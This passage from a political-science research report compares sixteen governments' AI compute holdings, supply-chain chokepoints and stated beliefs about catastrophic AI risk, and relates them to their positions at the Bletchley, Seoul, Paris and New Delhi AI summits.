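By a rough calculation, smuggling could more than double China's recorded share of the world's compute, though China would still own far less than American companies do. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's total, the total is about 20 million, and China's recorded holdings of a little over 1 million are a little over 5% of it. The smuggled chips are already in the world total, because their makers recorded them as sales to somebody else. Adding them to China's holdings raises its share to about 7% at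 the low end of the smuggling estimate, 9% at the median and 13% at the high end.

More recently, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is roughly seven times what OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was using for AI in December 2025.

Rented computing power is harder to include. Epoch AI notes that current American rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in data centres outside China, provided they pass certain checks. Such chips help a Chinese lab train models, but they are best treated as access rather than as a holding, because Beijing has no authority over the data centre and Washington could forbid the arrangement.

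### Control of a chokepoint

The third count includes countries that hardly appear in the other two, notably the Netherlands for ASML's lithography machines, Taiwan for TSMC's fabrication and South Korea for high-bandwidth memory. Japanese companies are strong in several chip-making materials and machines, including the light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires, though no single Japanese company has a position like ASML's.

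The main chokepoint the United States controls is chip design. Huawei offers an alternative, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China's chokepoints are in raw materials. Besides its near-monopoly on gallium, it has about 90% of the rare earths that chip production requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

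Holding one chokepoint does not protect a country from the others. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Brookings (2026) finds concentrated chokepoints at every level of AI production, from minerals and energy to models and applications, and concludes that countries should manage their dependence on one another because none can realistically escape it. A chokepoint score measures only what a country could withhold from others, so it leaves out that country's own dependence on them.

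### A score from 0 to 3

A simple score lets researchers compare the sixteen governments without implying more precision than the data allow. The thresholds below are a proposal, and researchers should settle on final values before looking at any votes.

| Score | Compute on its territory | Compute its companies own | Chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 10% or more of the world's total | About 10% or more of the world's total | Supplies nearly all of a critical input |
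| 2 | Less, but has chips suited to training | Between 1% and 10% | Shares a critical input with a few other countries |
| 1 | Only chips suited to running models | Less, but has one of the nine leading cloud companies | Supplies an important input that buyers could replace |
| 0 | None found | None found | None found |

The Netherlands shows how the scoring works. The 2023 census found two Dutch regions with AI chips, one of which offered the H100. The country therefore scores 2 for location. It can't score 3 because the whole EU has less than 5% of the world's compute. It scores 0 for ownership because none of the nine cloud companies in the later census is Dutch, and 3 for chokepoints because of ASML's monopoly. A rule that made cloud companies check their customers would cost Dutch firms little, but a rule that let an international body allocate lithography machines would threaten the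 country's main source of leverage.

China is harder to score because its ownership score depends on the estimate of smuggling. Estimates of the compute on its territory range from about 10% to 15%, and even the lower figure scores 3. Its companies' recorded share is just over 5%, which scores 2 for ownership. The median estimate of smuggling leaves that score unchanged, but the high estimate of 13% would raise it to 3, so a careful analyst would run any comparison with both scores. China also scores 3 for chokepoints because of gallium and rare earths.

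Applying the same rules to all sixteen governments gives the following results. Outside the United States and China, the location scores are based mainly on the 2023 census, and "regions" means cloud regions with AI chips.

| Government | On its territory | Owned by its companies | Chokepoint | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 (72–75%) | 3 (over 70%) | 3 (chip design) | Yes |
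| China | 3 (10–15%) | 2 (just over 5%; Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent) | 3 (gallium, rare earths) | Yes |
| Taiwan | 1 (1 region) | 0 | 3 (fabrication) | No |
| South Korea | 2 (4 regions) | 0 | 2 (memory) | No |
| Japan | 2 (4 regions) | 0 | 2 (materials, equipment) | No |
| Netherlands | 2 (2 regions) | 0 | 3 (lithography) | No |
| United Kingdom | 2 (2 regions) | 0 | 1 (Arm's processor designs) | American-owned (Google DeepMind) |
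| France | 2 (1 region) | 1 (OVHcloud) | 0 | No (Mistral trails the leaders) |
| India | 2 (3 regions) | 0 | 0 | No |
| United Arab Emirates | 0–2 (none in 2023; large sites planned since) | 0 | 0 | No |
| Singapore | 2 (5 regions) | 0 | 0 | No |
| Canada | 2 (2 regions) | 0 | 0 | No (Cohere trails the leaders) |
| Brazil | 1 (1 region) | 0 | 0 | No |
| Indonesia | 1 (2 regions) | 0 | 0 | No |
| Kazakhstan | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
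| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The rankings change sharply from column to column. Singapore had more AI regions in 2023 than any of the sixteen except China and the United States, but it scores zero for ownership and chokepoints. Taiwan ranks near the bottom in one column and ties for first in another. Only three governments score above zero for ownership.

Adding the columns would lose this information. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would each total 4, although a rule on fabrication would affect Taiwan far more than the other two. The analyst should use the column that matches the proposal under negotiation. The scores are also coarse. The United States and China both get a 3 for location, even though the United States has at least five times as much compute as China, so a comparison of the two should use their actual shares.

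A 0 means only that the censuses found nothing. They leave out government supercomputers and small local cloud companies, which may matter a great deal in a country like Kazakhstan. Ownership scores could also rise soon. Epoch AI lists Reliance Industries' planned one-gigawatt site in India and a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and run with several American companies. The scores leave out such projects because announced data centres are often late, and some never open.

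### Whether a company's assets belong to the state

Every score in the table credits a government with things that private companies mostly own. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a headquarters nor a factory in a country is enough to establish government control. Richardson and colleagues similarly argue that a government's legal claim over a data centre leads to real control only if the government can enforce the claim and the company cooperates.

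Taiwan, for example, gets a 3 for fabrication, but American rules restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, so Washington has used a chokepoint that the table assigns to Taipei. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent receives the profits and makes the final decisions. A British testing rule could still burden DeepMind, so the cost version predicts that Britain would take some account of the company's interests.

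One remedy is to check whether each holding that matters to a prediction meets Farrell and Newman's condition about suitable laws, and whether the government has ever used those laws. A chokepoint that a government has already closed to someone is better evidence of leverage than a market share. But this remedy also weakens the test. A government may have used its leverage because of its views on AI, and its score would then partly measure those views.

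### Matching the data to the date

Holdings figures go out of date quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth may since have slowed somewhat, as Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at a rate between these two, the world had four to seven times as much AI compute in December 2026 as in May 2025, the date of the cluster estimates, and at least three-quarters of that compute would be newer than the estimates. National shares may have changed much less than the total, since new chips have tended to go where the old ones went, but a country that opened one very large site in 2026 could have moved well up the list.

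For each negotiation, an analyst should use the last figures from before it began, because later ones may include data centres that a government won through the bargaining. The October 2023 census is a poor guide to who holds what today, but it suits the Bletchley Park summit, which took place one month later. The ownership figures for the end of 2025 suit the New Delhi summit of February 2026.

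## Establishing what a government says it believes about AI risk

An analyst can estimate how many AI chips a country has without its government's help. What a government says it believes about AI risk is harder to measure, because the evidence is whatever officials choose to say, and two careful readers may disagree about how worried a speech sounds. The analyst should therefore write down a rule for scoring statements before looking at any votes. Otherwise, knowing that a government later voted for limits can easily lead the analyst to read alarm into its speeches.

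### Which statements count

A government states its official beliefs about AI risk in four main places: speeches by its head of government, its national AI strategy, its representatives' statements at the UN, and the mandate of its AI safety institute, if it has one. (A safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.) Where these conflict, the analyst should rely on the source with the most authority to set the country's position, usually the head of government.

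If one official does not mention a danger, that does not contradict another official's warning about it. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told business leaders that global standards could unlock AI's potential while reducing its risks, as Borenstein reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). That week the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, spoke to the UN Security Council about preventing disaster. Burnham's words to a business audience were milder than Miliband's but do not conflict with them.

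Joint declarations should not count as evidence of what a government says it believes about AI risk. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which warns of "unintended issues of control", but signing it was a negotiating position. Negotiating positions are what the analyst is trying to predict, so using the signature as evidence of belief would be circular.

Surveys of experts and the public measure what those groups believe, which may differ from what their government says it believes. On 23 September 2026 the heads of two American frontier labs addressed the Security Council. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, quote Sam Altman of OpenAI: "We could lose control of the future to AI." At the same meeting Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI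 development or to constrain it with new global governance. An expert survey would include views like Altman's, but Kratsios spoke for the United States. Voters can also be more or less frightened than their government. Their opinions may eventually change official policy, so an analyst might record them as a possible cause of a government's stated belief, but not as a substitute for it.

As with holdings, the right evidence is the most recent from before the negotiation began, preferably less than a year old. For the General Assembly's February 2026 vote on the scientific panel, the American evidence is from September 2025, when Kratsios dismissed existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) as an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

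### A code from 0 to 2

| Code | What the government says |
|---|---|
| 0 | Names no catastrophic risk from AI, or rejects the idea |
| 1 | Names a catastrophic risk among other risks |
| 2 | Calls a catastrophic risk grave and urgent |

A catastrophic risk here is one that could kill a very large number of people or leave humanity permanently unable to control AI systems. Unemployment, deepfakes and harm to children do not count, however strongly a government feels about them. President Lula of Brazil told the General Assembly in September 2026 that failing to regulate AI and big technology companies would be "an unforgivable historical omission", according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His statement is urgent enough for a 2, but it would not score even a 1 because the danger he described was a few companies' power and their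 race "with no ethical boundaries".

Coders should go by the harm a speaker describes and ignore labels such as "existential". The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, a summary of a Security Council debate in September 2025, reports that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". But it ties the threat to misuse and weapons, and it attributes the view to "speakers" without naming a country, so it can't be used to code any government's position. If a government had said the same in its own name, the coder would need to record how it thought the disaster would happen as well as the score. A government that fears autonomous weapons might back a ban on them and still oppose safety tests for commercial models.

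A code of 0 covers both governments that reject the danger and governments that never mention it, so coders should record which applies. They should also record a government's statements about remedies in a separate column.

Two people should code each statement independently. Some of their agreement will be luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

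Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agreed on 13 of 16 governments and would agree on a third by chance, kappa would be (0.81 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### Coding Xi and Trump

President Xi Jinping (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He had earlier called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". Xi plainly names a catastrophic risk in the speech, so the choice is between 1 and 2.

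Xi's remarks get a code of 1 because they treat loss of control as one concern among several. Security was one of four themes, after economic growth, and in discussing it Xi also complained of countries "overstretching the national security concept". He did not describe what would happen if people lost control, or call the danger imminent. The case for a 2 is that a head of state raised the concern and linked it to the speed of progress.

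Two other versions of the speech show why coders should work from full texts. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) summarises the speech at length but leaves out the sentence on loss of control. It keeps the line about human control, so a coder with only the summary might be unsure whether to code 0 or 1. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the sentence but cuts the words before it about benefiting humanity and effective oversight, which makes the warning sound more prominent than it was. A summary or press report can therefore show that a government named a risk, but not that it failed to name one.

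In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Borenstein reports. That statement is about a remedy, so it belongs in the separate column. Trump then mocked people who had warned about climate change and were "now saying that AI is going to kill us all". This statement is about the danger, so it is coded 0 for rejection. He also conceded that every major technology "brings challenges", but that is too vague to count as naming a catastrophic risk. A press report is enough evidence here because the code depends on something Trump said, not on an omission.

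### Turning speeches into data

Coding by hand works for sixteen governments but would take a long time for every UN member over several decades. *Understanding state preferences with text as data* (Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2017) presents a collection of 7,314 speeches that governments gave in the UN General Debate, held each September, from 1970 to 2014. The speeches average 123 sentences and are all in English, using the UN's official translations where necessary. Among speakers whose office could be identified, 44% were heads of state or government and 49% were deputies or foreign ministers.

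General Debate speeches have an advantage over UN votes because no decision depends on a speech. A vote helps decide whether a resolution passes, so allies and aid donors may press a government to vote their way. A German diplomat told Baturo and colleagues that the speeches were "the most sovereign thing that a country does" at the UN.

To turn the speeches into numbers, the researchers treated each one as a "bag of words", counting how often each word appeared and ignoring order and grammar. They then applied a method called Wordscores to the 2014 speeches, assigning the American speech a score of +1 and the Russian speech −1. The method scores each word based on how often each of these two speeches uses it. If a word appears eight times per 10,000 words in the American speech and twice per 10,000 in the Russian, the probability that an occurrence came from the American speech is 0.8, so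 the word's score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Another country's speech gets the average score of its words, weighted by frequency. These raw averages bunch together, so the researchers stretched the scale before comparing countries.

They also used correspondence analysis, which needs no reference speeches. It finds the patterns of word use that best separate the speeches, and the researcher must then work out what each pattern means.

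Neither technique measures belief in catastrophic risk very well. Trump's passage contains "kill", "dead" and "disaster", so a bag of words would make it resemble a warning. The researchers removed common words such as "of", so "loss of control" would become two unrelated words. They also dropped words that appeared in too few speeches, which would exclude much of AI risk's technical vocabulary. An analyst would also have to add the speeches since 2014, and would find none from Taiwan.

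Word counts are better at showing how much attention a subject gets. AI came up in 128 of 194 General Debate statements in 2026, while only five delegations mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the 128 presumably include Trump's speech, so the rise does not show that governments became more afraid of AI.

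### Chinese statements on loss of control

For *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) collected 794 documents containing Chinese diplomats' UN speeches from 2024 and 2025, in the original Chinese, and sorted passages by hand into seven themes. AI accounted for 322 of the 8,451 coded passages, or just under 4%. They then counted how often a passage about AI also carried another theme.

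| Theme paired with AI | Passages | Share of pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 165 | 40% |
| Governance | 121 | 29% |
| Security | 54 | 13% |
| Society | 36 | 9% |
| Economy | 29 | 7% |
| Hegemony and the West | 7 | 2% |

The researchers conclude that Beijing presents AI mainly as a way for poorer countries to catch up, and keeps its principles vague enough to preserve flexibility in its domestic policy. The counts provide little evidence of how much Beijing fears catastrophe, because the scheme had no category for it. A warning about loss of control would probably have been counted under security, along with cybersecurity and data protection. The study's totals for "hegemony" are also inconsistent (196 in one place, 232 in another and 415 in a third), so comparisons that use that theme are unreliable.

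Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, searched directly for statements about extreme AI risks. They began with the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) and used the results to find related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They also looked for similar American statements, particularly testimony to Congress. In both countries they found concern about AI escaping human control and about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

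Wasil and Durgin's compilation has two weaknesses as evidence of what governments believed. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were very unlikely to find a government that dismissed those risks. They also included statements from scholars and company executives alongside those from officials. Of their seven example quotations on safety from China, only three come from a state body, the standards committee TC260, and two of those concern illegal or politically unacceptable content. In the third, TC260 told companies to be cautious with any model that could deceive people or copy itself.

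The compilation is out of date, because it dates from when the US government was building a safety institute and China had announced no plans for one. The US government now dismisses the danger, and, according to MIRI, China founded its own institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025.

MIRI's memo, updated in October 2026, contains newer statements, though MIRI chose them to show that China is willing to cooperate. It also mixes statements by officials with statements by scientists such as Yi Zeng, who told the Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. Zeng is a prominent government-affiliated researcher, but the ambassador, Zhang Jun, gave the official Chinese view at that meeting. Zhang compared uncontrolled AI to "a runaway wild horse" and said humanity must keep the ability to press a stop button.

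In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, but blamed it on reckless competition between countries. In September 2026 TC260 wrote that AI might develop beyond what people can anticipate or control, and that this possibility called for "attention and vigilance". It listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models. So officials have named the danger for at least three years, to both foreign diplomats and Chinese companies. Xi's sentence in 2026 fits this pattern, though Zhang's language in 2023 was stronger.

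### The sixteen governments in late 2026

Britain has the clearest case for a 2. Miliband told the Security Council that AI companies were warning "in stark terms" that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." By explicitly endorsing the companies' warning, he adopted it. Burnham's speech of 30 November 2026, on keeping humans in control of AI, also supports that score.

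France is harder to code. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the September meeting, the Council's first on the safety of increasingly capable AI. Barrot said that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. France also named a catastrophic risk, arguing that AI was making dangerous biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But President Macron's General Assembly speech, as reported, focused on protecting children and on France's wish to join the race to build frontier models. A provisional 1 fits best, though the full speeches could raise it. France's decision to call the meeting does not affect the code, because it was an action in a negotiation.

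The available evidence is too limited to establish what six other governments say they believe about AI risk. China Daily reports that President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea warned about unequal benefits from AI, but he may also have spoken about catastrophe. The same applies to President Lula of Brazil. Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* summarizes the September 2025 speeches by India, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore in about a sentence each, and those sentences cover only AI's benefits or its responsible use. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan spoke after Xi in Shanghai, but the Chinese ministry merged several leaders' remarks into one paragraph that mentions only "potential risks".

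| Government | Code | Statement and date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 (rejected) | Trump, 22 September 2026 | Borenstein |
| China | 1 (loss of control) | Xi, 17 July 2026 | Xi |
| United Kingdom | 2 (loss of control) | Miliband, 23 September 2026 | Borenstein and Peltz |
| France | 1, provisional (misuse, loss of control) | Barrot, 23 September 2026 | Xinhua; Center on International Cooperation |
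| South Korea | No clear statement | Lee, 22 September 2026 | China Daily |
| Brazil | No clear statement | Lula, 22 September 2026 | China Daily |
| India, United Arab Emirates, Singapore | No clear statement | UN speeches, September 2025 | Digital Watch |
| Kazakhstan | No clear statement | Tokayev, 17 July 2026 | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Taiwan, Japan, Netherlands, Canada, Indonesia, Kenya | Not coded | | |

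"No clear statement" means that the listed source does not settle the government's position, though a full speech or national strategy might. "Not coded" means that the government's documents have not yet been through the coding procedure, so it is not evidence that the government has said nothing. Neither mark is a 0, and entering them as zeros would make much of the world look unconcerned.

The American code should also be reported with its date, because Trump's tone shifted during the autumn. China's code depends on the rule about authority, and an analyst who gave more weight to Zhang's language might code China as 2. Any comparison should be run with both codes for China.

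Only four of the sixteen governments have a usable code, and all four are permanent members of the Security Council, but they differ from one another. The United States and China both have frontier labs and large holdings, yet one mocks the danger while the other acknowledges it, which would be surprising if stakes alone determined beliefs.

### Whether the statements are cheap talk

A warning in a UN speech commits a government to nothing, so a government could issue one without believing it, perhaps to look responsible or to slow a competitor. Baturo and colleagues accept that General Debate speeches are strategic. They give the example of President Obama, who was harsh about Iran's nuclear programme in 2012 but conciliatory in 2013, when the two governments were holding secret talks. The softer tone helped the negotiation and need not have reflected a new opinion of Iran.

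Strategic statements can still predict behaviour. Anyone who read the 2013 speech as a sign of Washington's next move would have been right, because an interim deal followed. The objection therefore weakens claims about what officials sincerely think more than it weakens forecasts of how they will vote.

Sincerity still matters when a proposal would burden a government, since one that doesn't believe its stated concerns will probably abandon them. The best check is to look for acts that would make little sense unless the government meant what it said, such as funding a safety institute or binding its own companies. Those acts must also address the specific risk the government says it fears. China has imposed rules on algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content, as Reuters reported in *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).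 These rules show that Beijing is willing to burden its own firms, but labeling content does nothing to stop a model from escaping control. TC260's instruction about deceptive and self-copying models is more relevant to that risk. So is the Chinese safety institute, although its existence is little evidence of sincerity without a budget and staff to match.

Reuters also notes that Trump has argued against new AI-specific regulation. That fits the American code of 0, but a government gives up little by declining to regulate, so it can't confirm the code the way a law requiring a large sacrifice could confirm a 2. For Britain, a law that allowed regulators to delay a Google DeepMind model would be much stronger evidence than Miliband's speech.

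Testing a government's stated beliefs by whether it has made sacrifices for them is unfair to countries with small holdings. Kenya, for example, can't prove its sincerity by imposing binding rules on a frontier lab, because it has none. An analyst who discarded every statement not backed by a sacrifice would keep mostly countries with labs, and that selection would make belief seem to depend on holdings. It is safer to record sacrifices in their own column and run the comparison with and without them. A country with no lab can still make sacrifices, for example by assigning scarce specialists to a safety institute or by turning down chips that come with conditions it considers unsafe.

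## Positions at the AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Over four AI summits, the number of countries signing the main text grew from 28 to 90, while uses of the word "risk" in it fell from 18 to zero.

| Summit | Countries signing | Uses of "risk" | Main undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | 18 | Study the risks of the most capable models together |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 | 22 | Work out thresholds for severe risk |
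| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | 1 | Widen access to AI and make it sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | 0 | Take note of voluntary schemes |

The European Union also signed all four. The texts differ in length, but by far too little to explain the drop.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain kept the first summit small, with about 30 countries. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has ten paragraphs, six of which deal with "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. The signatories warned that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. But they committed only to identifying risks together, writing their own policies and supporting a research network, and they encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities.

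The United States and China both signed. Both main explanations predict this when signing requires a country to give up almost nothing. Taiwan and Kazakhstan are the only members of the comparison set missing from the list, but the list covers only countries represented at the meeting, so their absence doesn't suggest that either refused.

The Seoul summit produced two main texts. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU backed cooperation between AI safety institutes in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further the next day. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) describes severe risks from models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and from models that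 could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers accepted a role in promoting outside evaluations of such models developed in their own countries. They also planned to identify the point at which a model without safeguards would be too dangerous, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit.

This text comes closer than any of the others to a rule that could burden a frontier lab, and the United States signed it despite having the most labs to evaluate. The signature counts only slightly against the cost version, because the text sets an ambition rather than a duty. The governments did not achieve that ambition. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the Paris statement shortly before that summit and found no mention of thresholds in it.

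China did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, though it did not rule out taking part later. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, nevertheless joined OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others in promising to adopt safety frameworks. Beijing's decision fits the idea that countries resist rules that would burden their own labs, since Chinese labs would have faced outside evaluations. It also fits a reluctance to join a process led by Washington and its allies. Brazil did not sign the statement either, and the burden on domestic labs does not explain its absence because it has no frontier lab.

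### Two refusals in Paris

The version of the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Its priorities include wider access to AI, sustainability, jobs, less market concentration and more coordination in international governance. In one short paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promise further work on AI's risks to "information integrity". There is nothing about weapons or loss of control. China, India and France signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

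The American government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The best official evidence is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit, in which he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He added that the future of AI would be won by building, from power plants to factories for "the chips of the future" (The Washington Times, 2025).

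A change of party in power explains the American refusal to sign the Paris statement better than a wish to protect the country's compute holdings does. The statement was not binding, and nine months earlier the United States had signed a text that placed more demands on its labs. The presidency had changed hands since then, but American holdings had changed little. China, which also had frontier labs and a large share of the world's compute, signed the Paris statement. The statement's clause on market concentration did affect an American interest, because American companies already owned most of the world's AI compute, but none of the reported objections concerned that clause.

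A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Baroness Twycross (2025), a government minister, repeated both points five months later in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. On this account, Britain refused because the text was too weak, which is what the belief explanation would predict of a government that took the danger seriously. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also called on countries not to sign because it found the statement vague and unambitious.

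The drafts support part of the British account. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, told Parliament in March 2025 that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" but could not reach agreement on every part. The 30 January draft that Transformer published is almost identical to the final statement, so any changes Britain sought after that date failed. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains a version with a footnote limiting the text to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits. But the Bletchley signatories had dealt with biotechnology and cybersecurity within that limit, so France could have included them too.

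Many observers thought Britain was following the United States. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, attribute the refusal to strategic alignment with Washington and a preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer before the summit that Britain should strongly consider declining if the Americans did. A press report reposted by Unique Tokens quotes a person close to the British government who called the wording "too restrictive", nearly the opposite of the public complaint. Downing Street denied any American influence, with a spokesperson telling the BBC, "This isn't about the US."

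Britain's behaviour a year later is a better test than any of these remarks. The New Delhi declaration contained even less on national security and nothing on global governance. If those gaps had been decisive in Paris, Britain should have refused again, but both it and the United States signed. The two governments made the same choice at all four summits, as the alliance and dependence explanations would predict. This is still weak evidence, because they changed course together only once and Britain may also have wanted to avoid offending India. But the alternative explanation requires that Britain cared enough about national security to refuse in 2025 but not in 2026.

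France and the Netherlands, by contrast, did not decide separately. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all the EU delegations voted to endorse the Paris statement four days before the summit opened, so the French and Dutch signatures are closer to one observation than two.

### An American signature in New Delhi

The New Delhi declaration's seven themes include access to AI resources, skills, science and energy efficiency. The declaration does not use the words "safety" or "catastrophic". Under the theme closest to safety, "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a shared collection of technical tools.

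Dawn reported 86 signatories, and ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88. An Indian government notice, *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), confirms that more countries joined after the summit closed. The figure of 90 comes from the official list by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

The United States signed the New Delhi declaration while objecting to much of what the summits had once been for. The head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the country would "totally reject" global governance of AI, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, argues that the United States refused the Paris text but accepted the New Delhi one because only the Paris text opened the door to supranational constraints. Neither text was binding,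 so the difference has to lie in the wording. The Paris statement includes the words "governance", "inclusive", "sustainable" and "diversity". The New Delhi declaration uses none of them and refers instead to "respecting national sovereignty". Participants in Paris had also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel on AI. The United States voted against that panel in February 2026, which suggests that its dislike of such language was genuine.

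The United States also had AI technology to sell. In the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios urged countries to adopt AI quickly and not to aim for full self-sufficiency. He announced new financing to help them buy American technology, and a scheme to include their leading AI companies in American export packages. India wanted poorer countries to have access to AI, and the United States could sell them that access. A text about access therefore suited the United States, which held the most compute, as well as many countries with hardly any. India also joined Pax Silica during the summit.

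### What the hosts wanted

A summit's host drafts the text and chooses the themes, so the change in agenda may reflect the hosts' positions in the supply chain. South Korea, a major maker of memory chips, oversaw a statement that encouraged companies to use "low-power AI chips". The Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper, mentioned the chips in its headline.

France had few AI chips but plenty of nuclear power, and it wanted data centres. The organisers of the Paris summit hoped it would bring investment to Europe's AI sector, according to the Associated Press's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). President Macron advertised the country's electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", and CSIS reports that France secured more than €109 billion in investment commitments.

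India, which scored zero for both ownership and chokepoints, made access one of its themes. It had reason to worry about supply because, according to ThePrint, an earlier American export rule had placed it in a "second tier" of buyers. The New Delhi summit also drew over $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* (2026). Companies' promises shifted from safety at Seoul to data on AI use and jobs at New Delhi, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

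Britain does not fit this pattern. In 2023 it had about as much compute on its territory as France and could have used the investment just as well. It also had a frontier lab, Google DeepMind, to protect. Yet the British government focused its summit on the dangers of AI. In *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, Scully (2023) stated the government's belief that "if we are to seize the benefits of AI, we must tackle the risks". France took the opposite approach at the Paris summit. Anne Bouverot, who organised it for Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them, according to Transformer.

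This comparison favours the belief explanation, though Bouverot's opinion may not have been the French government's. France had signed the warnings at Bletchley and Seoul, and it named a catastrophic risk at the Security Council in September 2026. A host seeking investment also had a motive to call the danger imaginary. President Yoon of South Korea, another host, said that risks and opportunities must be balanced, according to The Asia Business Daily. There is no clear statement to test from India, the remaining host.

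Each host's place in the compute supply chain explains fairly well what it added to the agenda, but not why catastrophic risk had to come off it, since the ministers at Seoul addressed both low-power chips and deceptive models. The hosts' beliefs explain that better, but the evidence comes mainly from Britain and France.

The Seoul and Paris summits also had co-chairs. Britain co-chaired Seoul and may have been responsible for its clauses on severe risk. India co-chaired Paris, so the emphasis on access there may be partly Indian. The number of countries attending also grew, from about 30 at Bletchley to more than 100 in Paris, and most of the newcomers had no frontier lab to regulate but wanted compute and training. France probably did not drop the subject just to keep American support, which it failed to do anyway.

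### What a signature is worth

A host that wants many signatures has a reason to dilute the text, and India wanted many. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, explained a one-day delay to the declaration by telling reporters, "We are just trying to maximise the number." eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026) reports that India then had more than 70 signatories and hoped to pass 80.

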